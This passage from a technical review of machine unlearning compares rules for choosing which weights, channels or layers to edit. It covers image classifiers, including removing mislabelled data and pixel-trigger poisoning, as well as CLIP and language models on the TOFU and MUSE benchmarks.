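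The experiment compared this rule with four others, using a reset and fine-tuning each time. The "most memorised" pictures are the 5% whose classification depended most on having the client's data in training.

| Weights reset | Forget accuracy, all pictures | Forget accuracy, most memorised | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest forget-set gradients (SalUn's rule) | 86.40% | 15.20% | 70.29% |
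| The same, early layers only | 87.48% | 18.80% | 72.87% |
| Smallest gradients on remaining data | 89.36% | 20.93% | 73.67% |
| Channels by weight × gradient (DEL's rule) | 90.79% | 23.60% | 74.40% |
| Largest forget-set gradients, late layers only | 91.84% | 26.80% | 74.65% |
| Retrained reference | 90.31% | 12.80% | 74.79% |

The five rules rank the same in every column, so the ones that forget more also lose more held-out accuracy. Most of the DEL experiments on CIFAR-10 show this pattern. DEL's channels come closer to the reference than Wei and colleagues' rule does, both on the removed data as a whole and on held-out data, although Wei and colleagues consider their rule the best balanced. Their rule is closer on the most memorised pictures, where the reference's accuracy varied by about nine points between runs.

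SalUn's rule led to less forgetting than DEL's rule in the experiments by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, but more in those by Wei and colleagues, even though both groups reset weights in a network trained on CIFAR-10. This may be because Wei and colleagues fine-tune the whole network after the reset, whereas Torkzadehmahani and colleagues keep most of it frozen. A ranking of selection rules from one training procedure may not hold under another.

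### Why the tests disagree about masks

DEL's advantage and saliency's failure to beat a random mask are compatible, because the experiments differ in the data they delete, the update they apply, their granularity and how they measure success. No study has varied these factors one at a time and included random masks, so how much each one contributes is partly a guess.

The most direct evidence is about granularity. With resets and a fixed budget, selecting channels preserved more held-out accuracy than selecting single weights, under all four scores and on both forget sets. A likely reason is that the highest-scoring single weights are scattered over many channels, so resetting them disrupts nearly everything the network computes, while resetting whole channels leaves the other channels intact. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The class-deletion experiment selected only single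 weights, so it doesn't show whether well-chosen channels would beat random ones there.

The type of update probably matters as well. A reset erases whatever a weight held, so selecting the wrong one does definite damage. Gradient steps barely change a trainable weight that has little effect on the loss, and the other trainable weights can compensate for a frozen one. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' results with random labels on CIFAR-10 fit this account. When the forget set was birds and dogs, held-out accuracy was 4.63 points below the reference with SalUn's mask and 4.33 points below with no mask. For the random forget set, it was 4.29 points below with the mask and 4.93 points below without it. But their channel rule gave the best forgetting with two gradient-based updates as well as with resets, so the type of update can't be the whole explanation. They ran their random-mask control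 only with resets.

A mask can also help less when a whole class is deleted. Any sufficiently strong update can bring accuracy on that class to zero, and the remaining classes don't need the forgotten pictures. When the forget set contains only some of the bird pictures, the network must become slightly worse on those while still recognising other birds, so an update can easily be too strong or too weak. Both studies trained roughly the first quarter of a ResNet-18's weights on wrong labels. Retained accuracy was 5.9 to 6.4 points below the reference when individual examples were deleted, but level with it when whole classes were deleted. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the type of deletion caused this gap.

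The measures of success also differ. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues examined only the network's outputs, so DEL could match retraining on all their tests and still leave information about the forgotten data in the features. Resetting whole channels might remove more of that information than gradient steps do, but they didn't probe the features to check. A match on outputs may not last. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that accuracy on forgotten examples could recover from about 50% to nearly 100% after further training on the retain set alone.

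## Poisoned and mislabelled data, found fully or in part

Most of the tests so far assume that the developer has a complete list of the bad examples, which is often unrealistic with corrupted data. A developer might check 5,000 of 50,000 training pictures, find 50 bad ones and conclude that about 450 more remain among the unchecked pictures. The forget set then contains only the 50 known pictures, and the retain set still contains the other 450 or so. The goal is a network that gives correct answers despite this, and a selection rule can help only if the developer can use the 50 known pictures to find the weights that the others affected.

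### Where a network stores wrong labels

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the common assumption that networks memorise odd examples in their last few layers, which would make those layers the natural ones to repair. They gave random wrong labels to 10% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, then trained two ResNets and a vision transformer until the networks had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels.

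They first compared, layer by layer, the total gradient $G_n$ from the mislabelled pictures with the total gradient $G_c$ from the correctly labelled ones. The two were about equally long in every layer, although only a tenth of the pictures had wrong labels. They also pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was learning the wrong labels. But this test could hardly have singled out a layer, because

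$$\big|\,\|G_c\|-\|G_n\|\,\big|\le\|G_c+G_n\|$$

and the combined gradient on the right was much shorter than either part. The two parts therefore had to be similar in length, wherever the network stored the labels.

A second experiment, layer rewinding, gives better evidence. The researchers took a finished network and replaced one layer's weights with its weights from earlier in training. During the first 30 of 50 rounds of training, the network had reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. Yet rewinding a single layer to before round 30 generally left the memorised labels intact, and rewinding the last layers had little effect. The layers that mattered most varied with the network and the dataset. In a ResNet-50, they were in the third group of layers for CIFAR-10 and in the fourth for MNIST. These layers were also important for correctly labelled pictures.

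In the third experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial random weights, froze the other layers and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network at some point gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had not been trained on those labels. The frozen layers must have held enough information to reproduce the errors, much as they did when EU-k retrained the last three layers in the 500-picture test.

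A low score in this experiment is weaker evidence, because the new layer may have reached a different solution. When the researchers retrained layer 5 on MNIST, the network reproduced more than 70% of the wrong labels partway through but fewer than 10% at the end. In the main text, they warn against concluding from such a result that a layer stores the labels, though in the appendix they call layers 4 and 5 important for memorising them.

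The drop below 10% suggests that updating a single layer may repair the network even when the wrong labels are spread over many layers. The frozen layers had held the errors, but the network stopped reproducing them after changes to one layer. The experiments undermine the assumption that the errors are in one layer, which a rule could find by position or by average sharpness. This repair needs a complete list of the wrong labels, since the new layer must train only on correctly labelled pictures.

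#### A few channels per picture

Memorisation looks more concentrated at the level of channels. For 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, Maini and colleagues switched off one channel at a time until the network's prediction for the picture changed. At each step they chose the channel that seemed most important to that picture and least important to a random batch of training data. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Accuracy on the rest of the training data was also about ten points higher after switching off the channels for a mislabelled picture than after doing so for a correctly labelled one. For both kinds of picture, these channels were spread across many layers in similar proportions.

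The number may be small partly because these predictions are fragile. A cat labelled "dog" still has a cat's features, which push the network towards the right answer, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the prediction. But the channels add up when the forget set is large. CritMem, which collects critical channels for every forgotten picture, reset 16% of the weights in tests by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues.

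Maini and colleagues then used a training method called example-tied dropout to choose in advance where the network would memorise. A fixed share of the channels in each layer is active for every picture. Each picture also has its own small selection of the remaining channels, reserved for when that picture comes up in training. The network tends to store features that many pictures share in the common channels and details of single pictures in the reserved ones. After training, the developer switches off all the reserved channels.

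| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced | Accuracy, correctly labelled training pictures | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Ordinary dropout and a sparse network of comparable size still reproduced more than 99% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10. Example-tied dropout needs no list of bad examples, but the developer has to use it from the start of training. It also made the network stop recognising some clean pictures, most of which were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset.

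### Hidden triggers and confused classes

Unlike random wrong labels, many real corruptions follow a pattern. Goel and colleagues built their benchmark from two such corruptions. In the first, an attacker turns 0.3% of a picture's pixels white in the bottom right corner (about three of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR picture) and labels the picture as class zero. The white pixels act as a hidden trigger: after training on 500 such pictures, the network tends to put any picture that has them in class zero. In the second, half the pictures in each of two similar classes have the other class's label. The classes are cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 wrong labels, and maples and oaks on CIFAR-100, with 500.

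The researchers gave each unlearning method a random sample of 10% to 100% of the corrupted pictures. They then measured accuracy against the true classes on held-out pictures that had the trigger or came from the two confused classes.

When the developer had found less than 80% of the bad pictures, retraining without those pictures didn't remove the trigger at all. Fine-tuning all the weights on the retain set also did poorly. Selective Synaptic Dampening largely removed the trigger with only 10% (50 pictures) found. On the confused classes, though, retraining improved steadily as the developer found more of the bad pictures, while dampening never did better than the original network.

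Dampening also did the most harm elsewhere. The table gives the change in held-out accuracy on unaffected pictures, in percentage points, averaged over the shares found:

| Method | Trigger, CIFAR-10 | Trigger, CIFAR-100 | Confusion, CIFAR-10 | Confusion, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 |
| Dampening | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 |

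#### Why retraining fails on the trigger

Removing some of the bad pictures changes the two training sets in different ways. Suppose the developer finds and deletes a share $a$ of the swapped cats and dogs. Among the cats and dogs that remain, the share with a wrong label is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-a)}{0.5+0.5\,(1-a)}=\frac{1-a}{2-a}$$

The share of remaining cat and dog labels that are wrong is 50% if the developer has removed none of the swapped examples, 33% if they have removed half and 17% if they have removed 80%. Each deletion raises the share of correct labels, so a network retrained after more deletions is better at telling cats from dogs.

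If the developer finds 400 of the 500 poisoned pictures, the other 100 still pair the trigger with class zero, and no picture in the training set shows the trigger with a different label. The network therefore learns the same rule from fewer examples. In a separate test, 100 poisoned pictures were enough to plant the trigger.

#### Why dampening needs only a small sample

Dampening doesn't train on the retain set, so the hidden pictures have no chance to teach the trigger again. Its selection score also hardly depends on how many poisoned pictures the developer has found. Let $q$ be the share of the training data that is poisoned, and let $P$ and $C$ be the average squared gradients at one weight on poisoned and clean pictures. If the pictures found are typical, the ratio that dampening uses is about

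$$\frac{P}{qP+(1-q)\,C}$$

This formula doesn't depend on how many of the poisoned pictures the developer has found. With 1% of the data poisoned, a weight that matters 100 times as much to poisoned pictures as to clean ones has a ratio of about 50, whether the developer has found 50 poisoned pictures or all 500. A smaller sample only makes the estimate of $P$ noisier. Because every poisoned picture contains the same trigger, shrinking the weights that detect it in the 50 known pictures also stops the trigger from working in the 450 unknown ones.

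When training labels confuse two classes, the network probably has no weights specific to the mislabelled examples. A cat labelled "dog" looks like any other cat, so the network processes it with the same weights it uses for correctly labelled cats. Shrinking those weights harms its recognition of all cats, and can't teach it a distinction that the contradictory labels kept it from learning.

Goel and colleagues looked for this difference in the ratios. With the trigger, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, while with confused classes the maximum was below 200. On CIFAR-10, the amount of bad data could explain part of such a gap, since the ratio should be at most 100 when 1% of the data is bad and at most 10 when 10% is. (The measured ratios exceed these limits, perhaps because the original dampening code squares batch averages.) But on CIFAR-100 both corruptions affect 1% of the data,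 and dampening still failed on the confused trees. So the kind of corruption seems to matter independently of the amount.

The benchmark makes the task easier because the pictures known to be bad are a random sample of all the bad ones, and none of them is actually clean. In practice, the sample could be unrepresentative if an attacker uses several triggers or a detector finds only the most obvious cases.

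### Deciding how much to dampen

The damage from dampening depends heavily on its settings. For each test, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of threshold and strength. They kept the one with the highest average of validation accuracy and the share of known bad pictures whose predictions changed. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) argue in *Potion* that this kind of tuning optimizes for the wrong goal.

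One of the targets is wrong because about a tenth of the poisoned pictures in a ten-class dataset already belonged to class zero. Their labels are correct, so changing the network's predictions for them would require damaging it. Accuracy on the retain set can also mislead, because a perfect repair can lower it. If 900 poisoned pictures remain hidden in that set, 810 of them with wrong labels, a perfectly repaired network will disagree with those 810 labels. Its measured accuracy will fall by about 1.6 points, which looks like damage.

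Potion dampens a larger share of the weights at each step and decides when to stop using only the accuracy on the known poisoned pictures, measured against their poisoned labels. It stops once this accuracy has fallen to 20% of its original value. The share follows the same logarithmic formula as in the earlier fixed-share version of dampening, but the fraction of bad data entered into the formula starts at 25 times the known value and grows by 10% per step. With 50 known pictures out of 50,000, the search starts by dampening about 1.25% of the weights and reaches about 2% after ten steps. The importance scores take most of the computing time, and Potion calculates them only once.

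The paper also changes the score. Loss-free dampening had used the gradient of the squared length of the network's output, and the new score, XLF, uses the length itself. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\|f\|^2=2\,\|f\|\,\nabla\|f\|$$

so under the old score a picture with an output of length 20 counted four times as much as one with an output of length 5. Removing this factor makes extreme scores rarer. That matters because a weight whose score on the training data is close to zero by mistake can have a huge ratio and lose nearly all its value. Neither score uses labels, but a trigger is visible in the picture itself.

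These are averages over the tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "Healed" is accuracy on pictures with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison. "Change" is the change in accuracy on held-out pictures without the trigger, in percentage points.

| Method | Healed, 10–100% found | Change | Healed, one picture found | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0.00 | 18.24% | 0.00 |
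| Retraining | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% | +0.11 |
| Dampening, earlier tuning | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% | 0.00 |
| Dampening, new search | 87.52% | −3.76 | 18.24% | 0.00 |
| Loss-free score, new search | 92.49% | −2.62 | 60.60% | −5.94 |
| XLF, new search | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% | −1.34 |

The three rows with the new search differ only in how they score weights. Between the Fisher score and XLF, healing rises by six points and the damage falls by more than half. This is some of the best evidence that choosing the right weights matters for removing a trigger, although the paper doesn't include a random selection of the same size. The search also helps by itself, cutting the damage by about a third. (The paper credits it with a cut of more than half, but that figure matches a comparison in which the score changed too.)

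When the developer has found all the poison, retraining works better than Potion. Retraining heals 99.99% and slightly improves accuracy on clean pictures, while Potion heals 94.50% and loses 1.19 points of accuracy. But Potion is faster, taking about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 141 for retraining.

Schoepf and colleagues kept the same settings for a vision transformer and other triggers. On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, Potion healed 97.28% with a fixed trigger and 97.67% with one that moved between corners, but only 80.78% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. A single example was never enough to remove the moving trigger. On the full ImageNet, healing fell to 70.83% for the fixed trigger, in part because it is harder to return a network's prediction to the right class when there are 1,000 classes.

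They didn't test switched labels, arguing that the network memorises each one separately, so the known examples give no information about the others.

### The grid of regularity and share found

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, arrange these cases in one grid. One axis is the share of corrupted data found, from 10% to 100%. The other is regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Randomly mislabelled examples have the least in common, examples from confused classes have more, and examples with a trigger have the most.

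REM, their own method, doesn't search for the weights that hold the corruption. It creates a place for the corruption and then discards it:

1. Add new channels with random weights to the trained network.
2. Raise the loss on the known bad pictures in the original part, until accuracy on their wrong labels falls below 20%. This uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), a version of gradient ascent designed to avoid wrecking the model.
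3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, bad pictures included, while continuing to push the known errors out of the original part. All the known bad pictures share one fixed selection of new channels, and every other picture gets its own random selection.
4. Delete the new channels.

The shared channels should learn whatever the known bad pictures have in common. Each selection contains 20% of the new channels, so a hidden bad picture shares about a fifth of its channels with the known ones. A clean picture has the same overlap, so the routing can't separate the two in advance. The method works only if the network uses what the shared channels have learned when it processes hidden bad pictures.

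The main test used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted pictures and a ResNet-9 with half the usual channels. The score multiplies the share of corrupted training pictures that the network classifies correctly by its accuracy on clean held-out data. REM's scores, in percent, were:

| Corruption | Before | 10% found | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 13.4 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
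| Confused classes | 36.8 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 71.0 | 74.3 |
| Random wrong labels | 45.0 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 77.2 |

Identifying 100 of the bad pictures works as well as identifying all 1,000 when they carry a trigger, but it hardly helps when two classes are confused. This is despite the confusion being milder than in the earlier benchmark, with a tenth of the two classes mislabelled instead of half. For random wrong labels, REM probably does worse than retraining even when all the bad pictures are identified. A network retrained without the 1,000 pictures would classify about 90% of them correctly, for a score near 82.

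Other methods each handle only part of the grid:

| Corruption | Part found | All found |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Potion works; retraining and example-tied dropout fail | Potion and retraining work; example-tied dropout fails |
| Confused classes | Potion fails; retraining improves gradually | Retraining works; Potion fails |
| Random wrong labels | Example-tied dropout works; Potion fails; retraining improves gradually | Example-tied dropout and retraining work; Potion fails |

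Example-tied dropout fails on the trigger because a network learns a trigger like any other feature that many pictures share, and so stores it in the common channels. Potion fails on the other two corruptions because it finds no small group of weights responsible for them. Its stopping rule probably makes this worse. The search keeps dampening more weights until the network stops giving the wrong labels, and by then the network may recognise very little.

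The averages over the whole grid show how much damage this does:

| Method | Corrupted pictures classified correctly | Held-out accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.72 |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 36.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.08% | 90.69% | 44.51 |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.52 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 56.97% | 88.00% | 50.11 |
| NPO | 64.84% | 87.59% | 56.40 |
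| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 |

If Potion kept its held-out accuracy at about 89% in the trigger tests, it must have averaged about 35% in the others. But this drop depends on how the network was trained. On networks trained with example-tied dropout, Potion scored 51.30 in the main experiments and 67.68 in a repeat with smaller selections of reserved channels. Only REM scored higher in the repeat.

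Redirection seems to account for only a small part of REM's lead. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and kept training against the known errors, the score was 69.82. So about 13 of the 17 points that REM gains over NPO come from these two steps, and fewer than four come from redirecting the errors to new channels.

### Matching the selection rule to the corruption

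Rules that pick a small number of individual weights by comparing their importance for bad and ordinary data are the better choice for removing triggers. The evidence is fairly strong, since dampening the chosen weights removed simple triggers across several networks and datasets when retraining could not. It is weaker for patterns that cover the whole picture, and none of the triggers tested were designed to evade the method. Retraining is still the better choice for a developer who is confident of having found every poisoned picture and has enough computing time.

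When labels are wrong at random, the channel experiments support updating small units spread over many layers. This agrees with the curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues, which removed most memorised labels without a list of the mislabelled examples by deleting weight directions that few examples use. In both cases, the researchers randomised the labels themselves and did not compare the chosen weights with a random set of the same size. A partial list is of limited use here, because knowing where the network stores one random error helps little in finding another.

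No selection rule in these benchmarks repairs confused classes. Finding more of the wrong labels helps steadily, and if the known errors are all cats and dogs, a developer can check the other cat and dog pictures next. However, the benchmarks test only selection rules based on dampening, not SalUn, DEL or average sharpness. The study that proposed average sharpness gave its method the full list of wrong labels and the correct labels.

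## Choosing layers in language and image-text models

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds its output to those numbers. An output matrix then turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Unrelated texts share the same tokens, so no row of this matrix corresponds to one unwanted fact the way a row of a classifier's last layer corresponds to one class.

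### Forget and retain gradients per layer

Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, change one layer along one gradient. They developed their method, SLUG, for CLIP, a model that learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the forget and retain losses at layer $l$, and $\theta_l$ for the layer's weights, they compute two scores:

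$$\text{importance}=\frac{\|g_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|},\qquad \text{alignment}=\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|}$$

A good layer has high importance and low alignment. SLUG keeps every layer that no other layer beats on both scores, and looks for the best balance among those. The reason for the alignment score is that a step of size $\lambda$ that raises the forget loss changes the retain loss by about $\lambda\,g_f\cdot g_r$, which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. SLUG computes the gradient once and finds the step size by a ten-step binary search. (The printed update subtracts the forget gradient, which would strengthen the link between a face and a name, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

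The main test was to make CLIP forget a celebrity. The forget set had 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of that person, and the retain set had about 7,900 other pictures. Retained accuracy was measured on two held-out datasets, ImageNet for objects and CelebA for celebrities.

| Method | Forgotten celebrity | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.05% | 60.12% | 61.38% |
| Raising the forget loss, higher learning rate | 0.00% | 35.88% | 24.92% |
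| Raising the forget loss, lower learning rate | 0.00% | 60.03% | 53.86% |
| SalUn, lower learning rate | 3.33% | 60.26% | 55.81% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.00% | 51.84% | 35.96% |
| SLUG | 0.00% | 59.96% | 58.32% |

SLUG keeps the most accuracy on celebrities among the methods that forget completely. But lowering the learning rate alone improves the plain method by 29 points, and SLUG beats that improved version by 4.5 points. SLUG's step size was also tuned on a small part of the test data, while the table shows only two learning rates for the plain method. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of SLUG's lead comes from choosing the right layer.

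The importance score has the same rescaling problem as average sharpness. Multiplying one attention matrix by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged but cuts the first matrix's importance by a factor of 100. Multiplying the gradient by the length of the weights, instead of dividing by it, would remove this problem.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, use a simpler score, the ratio $\|g_f\|/\|g_r\|$ (with a tiny constant added to the denominator). Rescaling a matrix doesn't affect this ratio, but the ratio ignores the directions of the gradients. Two layers show how this can lead to a different choice from SLUG's:

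| | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Ratio | Alignment | Rise in retain loss per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer B | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The ratio ranks layer B above layer A, although forgetting at B harms performance on the retain set and forgetting at A doesn't. SLUG's scores rank A higher if the two layers' weight matrices are the same size. Like the ratio score for single weights, the layer ratio would also be the same everywhere at an exact minimum of the training loss, so its ranking depends on training having stopped before that point.

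Ranjan and colleagues' method, FOM-UL, ranks the layers once, updates the top few, and adds the next layer if the model still remembers too much. The update raises the forget loss, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, and trains on the retain set. They varied the layers in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion weights, using a test based on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The scores measure word overlap with the reference text, on a scale from 0 to 10:

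| Layers updated | Number | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Highest ratio | 1 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Highest ratios, middle to late | 4 | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Highest ratios, mostly middle to late | 8 | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Early, middle and late | 12 | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Early only | 4 | 4.80 | 2.05 |

Updating four high-ratio layers makes the model forget far more than updating four early layers, and does less damage. This could be because the ratio identifies good layers to update, or because updating any later layers would have worked better than updating early ones.

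The reported numbers may also be wrong. On Llama-3.2-1B, Ranjan and colleagues report the same four average scores, to the last digit, for BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The scores match for the original model and all seven unlearning methods, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Share of task energy per layer

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, measure how much each layer changes when the model learns the unwanted task. They fine-tune small add-ons to the weight matrices on the forget set, which gives a matrix of changes $T_l$ for each layer. A layer's share of the task energy is

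$$E_l=\frac{\|T_l\|}{\sum_j\|T_j\|}$$

where $\|T_l\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The rule selects every layer with at least an average share. If four layers have changes of size 5, 3, 1 and 1, their shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the rule selects the first two because the average is 0.25.

QR-Erase then finds the main directions in each matrix, takes out the parts that a similar matrix for the retain set also contains, and subtracts what is left from the model's weights. An older method, UNLEARN, does the same with singular value decomposition, which takes about three times as long. Lizzo and Heck ran both methods on all layers and on the selected ones. In one test, a Llama model with 70 billion weights had to forget arithmetic but keep its scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

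| Method | Layers edited | Arithmetic | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 99.5% | 50.5% | 79.6% |
| QR-Erase | All | 81.3% | 47.5% | 78.0% |
| QR-Erase | Selected | 20.3% | 48.1% | 79.1% |
| UNLEARN | All | 82.8% | 48.2% | 77.7% |
| UNLEARN | Selected | 20.1% | 48.4% | 78.4% |

The choice of layers changes forgetting by about 60 points, while the choice of decomposition hardly matters. But according to the formulas, the localised edit subtracts the same matrices as the full edit, only from fewer layers. Adding the edits to the low-energy layers must therefore have brought arithmetic back from 20% to 81%. Lizzo and Heck don't explain how removing more of the task could restore it. Editing only the low-energy layers would help to show what happened.

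Lizzo and Heck also tested Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles speech as well as text. They trained it to identify speakers, then made it forget randomly chosen recordings. Compared with editing all layers, localising the edit cut accuracy on those recordings from 52.5% to 15.7% and raised accuracy on the retain set from 84.6% to 86.3%. Lizzo and Heck count this as an improvement, but other recordings of the same speakers presumably stayed in the training data, so a model retrained without the forgotten recordings would probably still identify the speakers in most of them. The edit to all layers may therefore have been closer to retraining.

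When QR-Erase had to forget a tenth of the authors in TOFU, localisation raised its utility score from 0.594 to 0.612, compared with 0.623 before unlearning. Forget quality, the p-value of a test for differences from the retrained reference, rose from 0.243 to 0.279. Both values pass the benchmark's threshold of 0.1, and the difference between them matters little.

The energy score does not include the retain set, which is used only later, when QR-Erase removes shared directions. A layer can therefore qualify because of changes that QR-Erase then removes. Computing the energy after QR-Erase would be a simple improvement.

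### Attribution to a band of layers

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, score a layer by how directly it writes the forgotten text. The feed-forward part of layer $l$ adds a vector $o_l$ to the hidden state. Its product with the output matrix's row for a token, $w_t\cdot o_l$, estimates how much the layer raises that token's score. This way of reading intermediate states through the output matrix is called the logit lens. GROM averages the contribution over the correct next tokens in each set and takes the difference:

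$$S_l=F_l-R_l$$

$F_l$ is the average for the forget set and $R_l$ the average for the retain set. In $F_l$, tokens count for more if they are more common in the forget set than in the retain set. A token that makes up 2% of the forget text and 0.5% of the retain text gets a weight of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, while one that is equally common in both gets zero. The developer sets the number of layers to update, and the rule selects the run of that many neighbouring layers with the highest average score.

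The edit takes no training. Let the columns of $X_f$ and $X_r$ be the inputs to the chosen weight matrix on $s$ forgotten and $r$ retained tokens, and let $D$ hold the desired changes to the outputs on the forgotten ones. GROM adds the matrix $P$ that minimises

$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|PX_r\|^2+\frac{w_f}{s}\|PX_f-D\|^2+\mu\|P\|^2$$

The first term protects the retain set, the second forces the change on the forget set, and the third keeps the edit small. The edit makes almost the whole desired change along input directions that only forgotten text uses, but about 1% of it along directions that retained text uses just as much, if $w_r$ is 100 times $w_f$. A single formula gives the solution, and the whole edit took half a minute on TOFU with a tenth of the authors to forget.

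Performance on the retained data varied a lot. In that TOFU test, the utility score stayed at 0.60. In MUSE, a benchmark of longer texts, the model's score for knowledge of retained material fell from 67.0 to 65.6 after it unlearned the Harry Potter novels. After it unlearned news articles, the score fell from 54.3 to 26.4, while a retrained reference model scored 53.8.

#### The control table

Batorski and colleagues then changed only the layers. Each score is the average of forgetting and retained performance, from 0 to 1 for TOFU and from 0 to 100 for MUSE:

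| Layers | TOFU, 10% forgotten | TOFU, 5% forgotten | MUSE, news | MUSE, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, same number as selected | 0.492 | 0.494 | 45.80 | 46.48 |
| Random, same number | 0.705 | 0.492 | 49.11 | 71.60 |
| Last layer of the band | 0.672 | 0.710 | 42.42 | 58.92 |
| Last two layers of the band | 0.716 | 0.723 | 44.17 | 64.66 |
| Selected band | 0.747 | 0.790 | 55.49 | 76.27 |
| Wider band | 0.740 | 0.735 | 45.53 | 72.33 |

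A TOFU score near 0.49 means the model forgot almost everything and was useless. Editing early layers led to this result in both TOFU tests, and editing the random layers did in one. The selected band has the highest score throughout, but its lead of 0.007 over the wider band in the first column is about the same as the variation between repeated runs (0.006).

The table is good evidence against editing early layers for this kind of removal, but much weaker evidence for choosing layers by attribution score. The selected bands are layers 11–15 of 16 in the smaller model and layers 26–31 or 28–31 of 32 in the larger ones. These are the last layers in every case, so a developer could have chosen them by position alone. The logit lens also tends to favour late layers. An early layer that detects an author's name may score very low, even if a later layer uses its output to produce the author's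 birthplace.

The random control is a single draw of non-adjacent layers. All the alternatives used the edit strength and retain weight of the selected band. On TOFU, the score for the same band fell from 0.746 to 0.551 when the strength was about three times too high, so tuning each alternative separately might have narrowed the gaps.

The score can also be misleading, because a model scores higher if it forgets more than retraining would make it forget. In the first TOFU test, GROM scores 0.75 and the retrained reference scores 0.70.

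### A layer for each input

All these rules make one choice for the whole forget set. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, choose a layer for every token that the model should stop producing. At each layer, they use the logit lens to find the token with the highest score. The boundary is the earliest layer from which the forgotten token stays on top:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\min\{\ell:\hat t_k(x)=t\ \text{for all}\ k\ge\ell\}$$

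Here $t$ is the forgotten token and $\hat t_k(x)$ is the top token at layer $k$ for input $x$. If the right name is the top token at layer 18, but not at layer 19, and is the top token again from layer 20 onwards, the boundary is layer 20.

The idea came from a transplant experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues copied the hidden state from a model trained on data about the TOFU authors into the same layer of a reference model retrained without that data. The transplant raised the share of answer tokens the reference predicted correctly from 61% to 100%. The 100% alone isn't surprising, because a transplant just before the output matrix would supply a finished answer. The more useful finding is that the earliest layer at which the transplant worked varied widely between inputs.

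TULIP's forget loss is the squared cosine between the hidden state at the boundary and the output row for the forgotten token. Its gradient reaches every layer up to the boundary and none above. The weights above the boundary can still change, because another loss term keeps the hidden states for retained data close to the original ones at all layers.

With 5% of the TOFU authors to forget, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.89, averaged over three runs, and a utility of 0.94. The next best method, LUNAR, steers hidden states towards refusals at one fixed layer. It reached a forget quality of 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and a utility of 0.84. In a smaller model with 10% of the authors to forget, LUNAR had the higher forget quality, at 0.37 compared with 0.16 for TULIP.

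Kim and colleagues also applied their loss at one fixed layer for all inputs. The best fixed layer was close to the end of the model, but using it gave worse forgetting than TULIP. Moving every boundary up or down by the same number of layers also made forgetting worse. They ran each of these tests once.

#### Adding the choice to existing methods

In another single-run test, they applied four existing objectives at TULIP's boundaries:

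| Method | Utility, original | Utility, with boundaries | Forget quality, original | Forget quality, with boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 |
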